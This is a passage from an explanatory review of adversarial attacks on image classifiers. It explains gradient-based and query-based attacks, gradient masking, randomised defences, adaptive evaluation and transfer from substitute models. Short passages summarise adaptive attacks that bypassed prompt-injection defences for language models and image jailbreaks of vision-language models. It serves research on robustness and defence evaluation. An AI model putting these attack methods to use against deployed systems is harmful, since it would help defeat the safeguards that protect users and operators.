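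A weakness of the measurement is that each class of seeds had only 300 photographs, and the researchers produced the other images by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering them. A box that held the full variety of seed photographs would probably be larger, although it could be vastly larger and still be tiny compared with the cube. The researchers also could not check whether the classes are well separated, a check they describe as generally intractable for real images.

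Although the theorem did not apply, the attacks became easier as the resolution rose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks of four designs on images from 64 to 400 pixels wide. Some had defences such as adversarial training. For the most robust model at each size, they measured the average squared change per pixel needed for 90 per cent of attacks to succeed. Between the smallest and largest images, the change needed fell by a factor of about 6 for the food images and more than 20 for the generated ones.

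Larger images have more pixels to change, and the total Euclidean distance to an error rose with image size, from about 2.0 to 5.2 for food. But the distance rose more slowly than the length of the images, so it became smaller relative to the picture.

Not every classifier has to show this decline. A defender could shrink each large image to 64 pixels wide by averaging neighbouring pixels and then use the small model. Averaging can't increase the squared change per pixel, so the combined system would keep roughly the small model's robustness, though it would lose some accuracy on ordinary images. The larger models were therefore more vulnerable than they had to be, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much of the effect comes from the data and how much from the design of the networks.

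A network's design can make it vulnerable before it is trained on any data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses an isoperimetric argument to show that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples. Because these networks are untrained, the result does not establish how close a well-trained model's errors must be to an ordinary input.

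An attacker may need a particular wrong label, as an intruder does with a face recognition lock. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that if every label covers at least a thousandth of the cube, aiming for a chosen label adds only about 1.5 to the distance, however many pixels the image has. The proof requires the same spread-out classes that they did not find in their measurements. In their experiments, targeted attacks did need larger changes than untargeted ones, but the difference shrank as the resolution rose, and a practical attack could reach every target label from every original class.

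Human vision is another reason to doubt that nearby errors are inevitable. Most research on adversarial examples assumes that people misread an image only after a large change. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if this is true, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with a very large number of random inputs, because their theorem would then apply to people too. They assumed this robustness without testing it. Ford and colleagues cite evidence that people recognise images in Gaussian noise much better than the models of the time did. This lower error rate would allow a person's nearest errors to be further away under the isoperimetric inequality.

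## Whether a model's response near one input can be hidden from an attacker

An ordinary photograph has thousands of dimensions, so a small change to it can cause an error even when random changes of the same size almost never do. To find the error, an attacker needs to know which changes lead towards it. Most attacks learn this by observing how the model's output shifts slightly when the input changes. A defender who can't remove the errors can try to hide these shifts.

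### The gradient as a local prediction

Suppose a model multiplies each of the ship photograph's 3,072 values by a weight and adds up the results. If the total score is positive, the model's label is "frog", and if it is negative, the label is "ship". An attacker who changes each value by an amount η changes the score by

w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ.

No single change may be larger than ε. The attacker should therefore raise a value by ε if its weight is positive and lower it by ε if its weight is negative. Every term then pushes the score upwards, and the total change is the largest possible:

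ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 and ε is 8/255, the score can change by at most 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 = 0.96. With random signs, most of the terms cancel, and the score typically moves by only √3072 × 0.01 × 8/255 = 0.017. If the ship photograph scores −0.5, fewer than one random pattern of signs in 10¹⁸⁰ would make the model classify it as a frog, but an attacker who knows the signs of the weights succeeds on the first attempt.

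Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument in 2014 to explain why changes too small to see can have a large effect. When the weights are all the same size, the chosen pattern moves the score √n times as far as a typical random pattern does. That is 55 times as far for the ship and 388 times as far for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values.

A neural network has no single list of weights, but its gradient plays the same role near a given input. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input value, which give the rate at which the output changes as that value changes. A standard procedure called backpropagation calculates all 3,072 slopes in one pass backwards through the network. The attacker can then treat the network as if it were linear around the photograph and move every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss L:

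x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method. The symbol ∇ₓL stands for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

Goodfellow and colleagues first tried the method on a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, for which the prediction is exact. With a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the model's error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent. A neural network trained on all ten digits mislabelled 89.4 per cent of the altered images. Training a network on digits with random noise only reduced the error rate to 86.2 per cent, because random noise has almost no effect on average in the direction the attack uses. Training on images made with the method reduced it to 17.9 per cent.

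### Why small steps work better

A one-step attack uses a single prediction for the whole distance ε, but the slopes may change along the way. Suppose an attacker can change two values by up to 1 each, and let x₁ and x₂ be the changes. The model labels the image "ship" as long as this margin is positive:

m = 0.8 − x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 2 × max(0, x₂ − 0.2).

At the original image, raising either value lowers the margin, so the one-step attack raises both by 1. Based on the gradient, the margin should fall to −0.7, but it is actually 0.9, because raising x₂ beyond 0.2 increases the model's confidence that the image shows a ship. An attacker who takes steps of 0.1 and recalculates the gradient after each one will discover this effect of x₂. They keep raising x₁ while x₂ stays around 0.2, and after eight steps the margin is −0.1.

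An iterative attack needs each prediction of the model's response to hold only as far as the next step, so it can succeed where a single large step fails. Iterative attacks did so against many of the early adversarially trained models.

Real networks do bend in this way. In 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* described Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it on networks made of many linear pieces. An image and its one-step adversarial example usually lay on different pieces, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This counts against linearity as a full explanation of why the errors exist. It matters less to an attacker, who needs the gradient to give the right direction and can recalculate it as often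 as necessary.

### Measuring the gradient from outputs

An attacker who can't see inside a model can estimate its gradient by sending it slightly different inputs. For the linear model, they could raise one pixel value at a time and record the change in the score. After 3,073 queries, including one for the original photograph, they would know every weight.

It is usually more efficient to change all the values at once. Let f(x) be the score, u a list of random numbers and μ a small step size. One measurement gives the estimate

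(f(x + μu) − f(x))/μ × u.

This estimate points along u if moving along u raises the score, and in the opposite direction if it lowers the score. Much of any single estimate is noise, but the noise averages out over many random directions.

A rough estimate can still be useful. For the linear model, 300 random directions would give the right sign for only about 62 per cent of the weights, but following those signs would move the score by about 0.24, or 14 times as far as a typical random pattern would.

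*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh et al., 2026) distinguishes attacks that use the model's scores from those that use only its labels. Score-based attacks may estimate the gradient, or try random changes and keep those that reduce the model's confidence in the right answer. Label-only attacks search for the decision boundary. For example, an attacker can start with a picture that the model labels "frog" and run a binary search along the line between it and the picture of the ship. Twenty queries locate a boundary on that line to within a millionth of the line's length. Label-only attacks usually need more queries overall because each answer carries less information.

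### How many queries an attacker needs

Głuch and Urbanke (2020) describe white-box and black-box attacks as two ends of a scale in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*. An attacker with unlimited queries would eventually know the model's response to every input, as a white-box attacker does. Głuch and Urbanke ask how many queries an attacker needs to do at least half as well as one with full knowledge of the model. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the learning algorithm, but not the training examples.

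The answer depends on how unpredictable the decision boundary is to someone who hasn't seen the training data. Suppose an attacker prepares a plan that specifies how to alter every input. Let s be the share of possible trained models on which the best single plan works. With two classes, each query has two possible answers, so q queries have at most 2^q possible sets of answers. The attacker can therefore choose between at most 2^q plans, which together work on at most a share 2^q × s of the models. If the attacker may fail with probability κ, this gives

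q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/s).

If the best plan works on one model in a million and κ is 1 per cent, the attacker needs at least 20 queries.

The number of queries an attacker needs can depend heavily on the shape of the model's decision boundary. Suppose the data lie on two parallel lines, one for each class. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example, so its boundary zigzags depending on where the examples fall. Głuch and Urbanke prove that, to do nearly as well against this classifier as someone with full knowledge, an attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples. If the model instead separates the classes with one straight line, the attacker can find two points on that line by repeated halving. Those points give the approximate position of the whole boundary, however many training examples the defender used.

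They also studied the network that Gilmer and colleagues trained to tell two concentric spheres apart. Its boundary is an ellipsoid, which takes about d² numbers to describe in d dimensions. Głuch and Urbanke suspect that about d² queries are enough to attack it, or roughly 250,000 in 500 dimensions if we ignore constant factors. For a simplified version of the network's errors, they prove that an attack needs at least on the order of d queries.

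For a broad class of learning algorithms, better ordinary accuracy also raises the minimum number of queries an attacker needs, but only slowly. Reducing the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million adds about 13 queries to the minimum if the model remains equally vulnerable to a white-box attacker. These are lower limits, so a real attack may need far more.

The results are less reassuring for a defender who has to protect every photograph. Głuch and Urbanke count the queries needed to exploit errors across the whole range of inputs, and acknowledge that attacking one given input is a different question. An attacker who cares about only one point can ignore most of the nearest-neighbour classifier's boundary. The zigzags elsewhere make the whole model harder to predict but don't necessarily protect that point.

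Głuch and Urbanke also describe a defence that adds randomness to any accurate classifier with two well-separated classes, while at most doubling its error rate. The guaranteed number of queries grows with the distance between the classes divided by the product of √d and the attacker's budget. For inputs with 3,072 values, again ignoring constants, a guarantee of 100 queries would require a budget about 5,500 times smaller than the distance between the classes. They write that a general defence guaranteeing a number of queries exponential in d would arguably solve adversarial robustness, but no such defence is known.

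### Removing the clues but not the errors

Goodfellow and Papernot use a thought experiment to show how a defender can hide a model's gradient from an attacker. Suppose a model gives an image a 99.9 per cent probability of being an aeroplane and a 0.1 per cent probability of being a cat. A tiny change to the image slightly alters these probabilities, so an attacker can see which changes make "cat" more likely. If the defender makes the model output only "aeroplane", a tiny change almost never alters the output, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to change the image.

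However, the model still gives every image the same label as before, so the defender hasn't corrected any errors. An attacker who guesses where an error lies can still use it. Training a second model that does have a gradient, and looking for errors there, makes guessing easier. The attacker can also search for errors using only the labels that the defended model returns.

Researchers call this kind of defence gradient masking, and it can happen by accident. Goodfellow and Papernot report that early adversarial training and defensive distillation both flattened the model's response around its training images. Direct attacks on these models often failed, but adversarial examples made for other models often worked. Both methods had reduced the information available to an attacker more than they had reduced the model's errors.

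### Nine defences from one conference

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers argued, without offering a proof, that their methods withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning their design prevented an attacker from calculating a useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven completely and the other partially, under the threat model each paper specified.

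"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" identifies three ways a defence can obstruct the gradient. The table gives an example of each, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

| Obstacle | Example | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gradient is missing or wrong | Thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
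| The gradient changes randomly | Random resizing and padding of the image | 32.8% | 0% |
| The gradient vanishes or explodes | PixelDefend, which uses a long calculation to clean the image | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. A slight change in the pixel usually leaves these digits the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. But the number of ones still rises with the pixel value. Athalye and colleagues ran the real defence to get the model's output, but calculated the gradient with a smooth approximation of the encoding. This gradient was slightly inaccurate at each step, but still good enough to find inputs the model got wrong.

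Hiding the gradient can also mislead the defender. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80 per cent under attack. The new attack reduced this to 30 per cent, which is lower than adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The training had used an attack that worked poorly against the encoding, so the model had not learned to resist a stronger one.

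The other two defences used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their accuracy below what the developers had claimed. This makes it less likely that the attacks would have broken any defence they were tried on. The study covered only nine papers from one conference, and it left out two defences with proofs and one that claimed to resist only black-box attacks.

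Defenders can check for obfuscated gradients themselves. An iterative attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack, and an attacker with full knowledge of the model should do at least as well as one without it. Random sampling shouldn't find errors that a gradient-based attack misses, and an attack with no limit on the size of the changes should always succeed. If the model fails any of these checks, the attack is probably stuck, and a good score is weak evidence that the model is robust. Thermometer encoding failed the second check, because adversarial examples made for another model reduced its accuracy to 67 per cent, while the developers' white-box attack reduced it only to 80 per cent.

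### Averaging over randomness

A random defence seems harder to predict than a fixed one. If a system resizes and pads each image by random amounts, the gradient an attacker computes for one combination of size and padding may be wrong for the next. The defence's developers considered attacks on a few fixed combinations but thought attacking many more at once would be computationally impossible.

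The attacker doesn't have to predict each random choice, because the average response is stable. Let t(x) be the image after a random transformation t, and let E be the average over all such transformations. The gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients:

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))].

The attacker can therefore draw several transformations, calculate a gradient for each and move in the average direction, a technique called expectation over transformation. The random part of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so ten samples reduce it by a factor of about three. Athalye and colleagues found that ten samples were enough against a defence that randomly switched off parts of the network, reducing its accuracy to zero. Against random resizing, they made images that the model mislabelled ten times out of ten.

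Averaging also benefits defenders. *Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that averaging a random system over all its random choices gives a deterministic classifier, and argues that researchers should test this averaged classifier. Otherwise an attack may count as successful because the system mislabeled an image on one random draw, even if it usually labels that image correctly.

But an attacker may need a randomised system to fail only once. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who sends the same image repeatedly until the system makes a mistake. If the system is right with probability p each time, the chance that it is right N times in a row is p^N. If p is 99 per cent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. If the defender instead makes the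 random choice once and keeps it, the chance of a mistake on that image stays at 1 per cent, because every attempt gets the same answer.

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether random defences need their randomness to withstand white-box attacks. They made fixed versions of three defences by reusing the same noise for every image. For randomised smoothing, the fixed and random versions were equally robust once each vote used about five noisy copies. A second defence, which adjusts images using a model of what ordinary data look like, performed almost identically with fixed or random noise.

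The third defence, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image generator. Under attack, the random version was 88 per cent accurate and the version with one fixed noise pattern was 67 per cent accurate. Alternating between two patterns raised the figure to 83 per cent, and three patterns matched the fully random version. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from removing the noise. But a system that alternates still changes from one query to the next, so part of the 88 per cent may reflect the difficulty of attacking a system that keeps changing. An attack that averaged over the patterns might have done better.

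### When randomness helps

Randomness can help if the attacker has to commit to an image before the defender makes the random choice. Suppose a defender has two models, and each misclassifies one slightly altered version of the ship photograph, but not the same one. If the defender always uses the same model, an attacker who knows which one succeeds every time. If the defender tosses a coin to pick the model for each query, either altered image works only half the time.

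Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this result in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They show that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst-case guarantee. The theorem assumes that the attacker is penalized at least slightly for altering images, and so leaves an image alone when changing it would achieve nothing.

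Randomness helps the defender less if the attacker can retry. With the two models, an attacker who sends the same image five times has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Like detection, randomness therefore does more to stop a spammer than to stop a phone thief who can keep trying.

A defender can sometimes get much of the benefit of randomness without making a new random choice for each query. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) analyses a system that draws a set of random choices in advance, keeps them and takes a majority vote. If most of the possible choices would label an altered image correctly, the vote will very probably be correct too. The number of votes needed grows with the logarithm of the number of changes available to the attacker. For the 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered ships this logarithm is about 8,700, so voting could take a lot of computation. Voting also doesn't help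 the defender with two models that disagree, because only half of the choices are right.

Random noise has a clearer benefit against attackers who rely on queries. These attackers compare the model's outputs for two nearly identical images. Byun, Go and Kim (2021) note in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* that this comparison assumes each output corresponds exactly to the image sent. If the defender adds a little noise to every input, part of the difference between two outputs comes from the noise.

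According to *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), the protection depends on the size of the defender's noise relative to the attacker's test changes. In the linear example, if the noise is twice as large as those changes, the attacker would need about nine times as many measurements to estimate the gradient equally well. This noise would typically move the score of an ordinary image only slightly, so few labels would change.

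The attacker can respond by making larger test changes, which stand out more clearly from the noise. When Qin and colleagues set the noise and the test changes to the same small size, one standard attack almost never failed. But larger test changes make the estimate less accurate, because the slope varies more over longer distances. Making the test changes five times larger raised the failure rates of two attacks on ImageNet models from about 5 per cent to 23 and 26 per cent. The defender can't add unlimited noise, because too much makes the model less accurate on ordinary images.

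Averaging still works in this setting, but each repetition requires another query. Reducing the noise by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many queries. A white-box attacker can run a copy of the defence privately and needs only computing time.

### Misleading scores

Attackers can average away random noise by repeating a query, so Javeri and colleagues propose returning scores that are wrong in the same way every time. Their system alters the probabilities so that an attacker who follows them moves in an unhelpful direction. It never changes the top label and limits how far the probabilities may move, so ordinary users lose little. In the developers' own tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this substantially reduced the success of score-based attacks.

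Changing a model's output probabilities but not its labels leaves its errors where they were, as in Goodfellow and Papernot's thought experiment. An attacker can ignore the probabilities and search using only the labels. This usually takes more queries, so the defence can still be worthwhile where the defender limits queries or charges for them.

Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence hasn't made a model more robust if it merely increases the time needed to find an adversarial example from one second to ten. That standard is fair when the attacker has a copy of the model. But on a live system, an attacker who would otherwise go unnoticed could be banned if the attack takes ten times as many queries. The increase offers less protection if queries are cheap and nobody monitors them. Some systems try to detect attackers by comparing each query with earlier ones, but *The Adaptive Arms Race*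 (2023) cites adapted attacks that got past a leading defence of this kind.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence that hides information may look excellent in a test that doesn't account for the hiding. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend testing every finished defence with an adaptive attack that is limited only by the threat model.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes one such test that went wrong. The developers of a defence had evaluated it mainly against attackers who didn't know it existed. They also tried an adaptive attack, but it did hardly any better, which suggested that the attack was badly designed. They had made several adversarial examples with a weak method and averaged the finished images. Averaging the gradients at every step would have made the attack stronger, because each step would have followed a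 better prediction of the model's response.

Even an adaptive attack can miss errors, and randomness makes a failed attack harder to interpret, because the model may be robust or the tester may have taken too few samples. Partly for this reason, Lucas and colleagues recommend that defenders avoid randomness where they can. If the defence is deterministic, a tester can also search parts of the region around an image systematically and compare the results with the attack's.

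The same problem arises with language models. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that tests with non-adaptive attacks can overestimate a defence's security. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to bypass all twelve published defences they tested, succeeding more than 90 per cent of the time against most.

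## How attackers use a second model in place of one they cannot see

An attacker who estimates a gradient from a model's outputs may need thousands of queries for a single image, which the defender can log or limit. The attacker can avoid most of these queries by training or downloading a substitute model, using its gradient to find adversarial examples, and sending only the finished images to the target. The method depends on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another.

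### Training a copy from labels

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, tried this on classifiers that ran on companies' servers. Their attacker doesn't know the target's design, parameters or training data and sees only the label it gives each input. To build a substitute, the attacker

1. collects a few suitable inputs, such as ten images of each digit;
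2. asks the target to label them;
3. trains the substitute on the labelled images;
4. makes a new image from each one by moving every pixel a small step in the direction that most affects the substitute's output for that label;
5. adds the new images to the set and goes back to step 2.

Each round doubles the number of images, so 100 become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. Step 4 concentrates the queries where the substitute's output changes fastest, which helps the substitute learn the target's decision boundary. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn.

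Papernot and colleagues first attacked MetaMind, an online service that trained neural networks on its customers' data. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits, and 36 hours later the service gave them access to a classifier that was 94.97 per cent accurate, without revealing its design. They trained one substitute starting from 150 other MNIST digits and a second starting from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad. They then used the fast gradient sign method on each substitute to alter 10,000 test digits. MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24 per cent of the digits made with the first substitute and 78.72 per cent of those made with the second.

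Attacks on services run by Amazon and Google took fewer queries. With 800 labels from each target, a simple substitute (logistic regression) produced digits that fooled Amazon's classifier 96.19 per cent of the time and Google's 88.94 per cent. A refined method with 2,000 queries raised the figure for Google to 97.72 per cent.

These results are a decade old, and the targets were easier to attack than the companies' names might suggest. Papernot and colleagues trained all three classifiers themselves by uploading MNIST digits. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service in this experiment was meant for training models on customers' own data, whereas Google trained its Cloud Vision model on large amounts of Google's data. Amazon's classifier was a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model.

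The budget was also large, allowing each pixel to change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76 of 255 levels, although people could still read the digits. Transfer depended heavily on this budget. In a test against a target on the researchers' own computer, 22 per cent of the altered digits fooled it at a budget of 0.25, compared with 85 per cent at 0.5.

### How accurate the copy has to be

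The substitutes were poor classifiers. The one that started from MNIST digits labelled 81.20 per cent of test digits correctly, and the one that started from hand-drawn digits labelled only 67.00 per cent correctly. In a similar experiment with 43 kinds of traffic sign, a substitute with 60.12 per cent accuracy produced adversarial examples that transferred at least as well as those from substitutes with 71.42 per cent accuracy.

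The linear model from the previous section shows why a poor copy can be good enough. It gives the ship photograph a score of −0.5, and an attacker who knows the sign of every weight can raise the score by 0.96, which is more than enough to change the label to "frog". Suppose the attacker takes the signs from a substitute that gets a share a of them right. The correct signs push the score up and the wrong ones push it down, so the score rises by

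(2a − 1) × 0.96.

This is greater than 0.5 if the substitute gets more than about 76 per cent of the signs right. With twice the budget, 63 per cent is enough, which helps explain why transfer improves so much at larger budgets. The substitute does not need to get the size of any weight right. If the target is a neural network, the signs only have to match near this photograph.

Papernot and colleagues found this partial agreement when they compared the signs of the gradients in the target and several substitutes across 10,000 digits. Two random patterns would agree on about half the pixels. The substitutes agreed with the target more often than that, especially near the centre of the image, where the digit is. Substitutes whose adversarial examples transferred less well agreed with the target on fewer pixels.

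Copying a model exactly would take far more queries than training a substitute. Papernot and colleagues cite an earlier attack by Tramèr and colleagues that used 108,200 queries to recover the 2,225 parameters of one small network. Papernot and colleagues' substitutes had more than 100,000 parameters but needed only 2,000 queries, because the attacker wasn't trying to match the target's parameters.

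The substitute doesn't have to be the same type of model as the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that adversarial examples transfer between neural networks, decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other types of model. A decision tree has no useful gradient, but the attacker can take one from a neural network that imitates it. For the same reason, gradient masking gives little protection against substitutes.

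### Patterns that models use and people don't see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples transfer between models because separately trained models learn the same real patterns from the data, some of which people can't see. Transfer would be surprising if adversarial examples exploited random accidents of training, since those would differ from one model to the next.

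They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the correct label:

E[y × f(x)] > 0.

It is robustly useful if this remains true when an attacker makes the worst change within the budget:

E[min over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of y × f(x′)] > 0.

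A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. The shape of a dog's ears may be robust, because a small change to each pixel leaves the ears visible. A faint pattern of pixel values might be more common in photographs of dogs than of cats, but a small change could remove it or replace it with the pattern for cats. Ordinary training rewards a model for using both kinds of feature.

To test whether such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to people:

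1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. They chose a wrong class for each training image. For a photograph of a dog, this might be "cat".
3. They used the network's gradient to change the photograph slightly until the network classified it as a cat. To a person, it still showed a dog.
4. They changed the image's label to "cat".
5. They trained a new network on these images and labels only.
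6. They tested the new network on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

When Ilyas and colleagues chose the wrong classes at random, the new network labelled 63.3 per cent of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for training on the original images. If the small changes were meaningless noise, the network would have learned nothing useful about real images.

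A second version of the experiment provides stronger evidence, although the score was lower. In this version the original class determined the wrong label, so every dog might be labelled "cat" and every cat "deer". A network that learned from the visible shapes would call real dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The new network got 43.7 per cent right, so it must have learned a good deal from the small changes. The random version is less conclusive because, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, the changes can also carry a little information about visible features. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9 per cent for the random version and 64.4 per cent for the second.

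They also tried the reverse, constructing images that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network and then training a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network was much more robust than one trained on the original photographs, even though its training included no attacks.

If networks learn the same non-robust features, an attack that reverses one of these features should work on all of them. To check this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the second mislabelled set. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from that set. Five designs are too few to establish a general rule, but the theory predicts this result.

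### Other explanations for shared errors

Some adversarial examples don't use these features. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Nakkiran, who made adversarial examples that didn't transfer and found that a network couldn't learn to classify from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots in one set of weights. An attacker using a substitute model has no reason to expect the target to have the same blind spots.

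Researchers also disagree about what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless patterns in the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are. If they were as useful as natural features, a model should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

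Another explanation is superposition, in which several features share the same numbers in a layer. This happens because a network often has to represent more features than the layer has numbers. Sharing works because most features are absent from most images, but features that share numbers can interfere with one another.

Suppose a network has to pass on the evidence for four classes using only two numbers. The first number is the evidence for "ship" minus the evidence for "lorry", and the second is the evidence for "frog" minus the evidence for "cat". An image has 0.6 units of evidence for a ship, 0.5 for a frog and none for the others, so the network classifies it as a ship. An attacker then adds 0.15 units of evidence for a lorry. Ship still has the most evidence, but the first number falls to 0.45, below the second, so the network classifies the image as a frog.

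The same image fools any other network that pairs the classes this way. If a second network stores "frog" minus "lorry" and "ship" minus "cat", the added evidence lowers the frog's score instead, and the attack fails.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on small networks with artificial data. When the evidence for different classes appeared independently, networks with different random starting points arranged their features differently, and 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When the evidence for certain pairs of classes appeared together, 33 per cent transferred. When correlations linked all the classes, the networks arranged their features almost identically, and 98 per cent transferred. When a network had a separate number for each class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

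The evidence from real images is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues used the arrangement of classes in a network's last layer to predict how an attack would affect the scores of other classes. When they made the network represent CIFAR-10's ten classes with only two numbers, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89, but the network labelled only 58.7 per cent of ordinary images correctly. With ten numbers, accuracy was 89.3 per cent and the correlation fell to 0.16, so interference in the last layer explains little about attacks on the more accurate network. A strong training penalty on large weights raised the correlation to 0.79 without this artificial bottleneck. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't necessary for them.

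Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition could be the main cause of adversarial examples. They found that adversarial training reduced superposition in small artificial networks. For ResNet18, an image classifier, they measured superposition indirectly, by how accurately a second network could reconstruct the classifier's internal activity from a small number of features. The reconstruction was more accurate when the classifier was more robust, which fits the theory. But nobody knows how to change the amount of superposition in a real network directly, so they couldn't test whether it causes adversarial examples there.

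Gorton and Lewis can also explain why a network can learn from the mislabelled images. On their view, the small changes activate combinations of useful features that interfere with one another. They reinterpreted the result after it was known, whereas Ilyas and colleagues designed the experiment to test their own theory, and it worked on real photographs. Both explanations may be partly right. Each implies that models trained on similar data will tend to share errors, so an attacker should choose a substitute whose training data resemble the target's.

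### Using several substitutes

An attacker who doesn't know which substitute model most resembles the target can attack several at once. At each step, they change the image in the direction that raises the average loss across all of them. This favors changes that work on most of the models over those that exploit a peculiarity of one.

In the linear example, suppose each of nine substitutes gets 62 per cent of the target's signs right, and their mistakes are independent. Changing the ship's label takes 76 per cent, so no single substitute can do it. A majority vote of the nine gets about 77 per cent right, which is just enough. Models trained on the same data usually share some mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

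In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu and colleagues (2017) found that untargeted examples made with a single substitute transferred easily between ImageNet models. Targeted examples often fooled the second model too, but almost never into giving the label the attacker wanted. When Liu and colleagues attacked several models together, many of the targeted examples transferred with the intended label. These examples also fooled Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service whose model and training data the researchers had not seen.

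### Where transfer is weak

Using several substitute models doesn't always help an attack transfer. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) searched for images that would make a model that answers questions about images comply with harmful requests. The images worked on the models used in the search, whether one or several, but had little or no effect on most others. They transferred with partial success only between closely related models, such as two versions of one model from different stages of training. One reason these attacks transfer less well than attacks on classifiers may be that making a model write a harmful answer is a more specific goal than making a classifier choose any wrong label.

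Adversarial training can also reduce transfer. When Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on attacks with a budget of 0.3, only 1.31 per cent of the examples from a substitute fooled it at that budget, and 10.30 per cent did at a budget of 0.4. When they trained it with a budget of 0.15 instead, 38.54 per cent of the examples fooled it at 0.3.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) give more recent figures in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They ran nine transfer attacks on a collection of 181 image classifiers, using 18 as substitutes and the rest as targets. The "defended" models came from RobustBench, and the perturbation budgets were 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table gives the average error rate of each group of targets under the attack that worked best against it.

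| Targets | No attack | Undefended substitute | Defended substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5.98% | 98.43% | 95.48% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.28% | 16.89% | 29.47% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.22% | 71.09% | 56.15% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.34% | 32.01% | 36.49% |

Transfer attacks are still very effective against ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers. They are much weaker against defended models, but most earlier tests understated their strength by using only undefended substitute models. On defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack from an undefended substitute added 4.61 percentage points to the error rate, while the best from a defended one added 17.19. The defended substitute's degree of robustness made little difference.

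Attackers still do much better when they can see the model. The best transfer attack raised the error rate of defended ImageNet models to 36.49 per cent. In Bunzel's comparison, which used a different selection of models, white-box attacks with the same budget raised the error rate to about 53 per cent.

These figures also depend on the attacker having the target's training data or something close to it. The ImageNet classifiers were all trained on the same public photographs. An attacker may not know what data a company used for a private model, and would have to guess it or query the model for labels. If the guess is good, the attacker may need to send only one image, so a limit on queries would not stop the attack.

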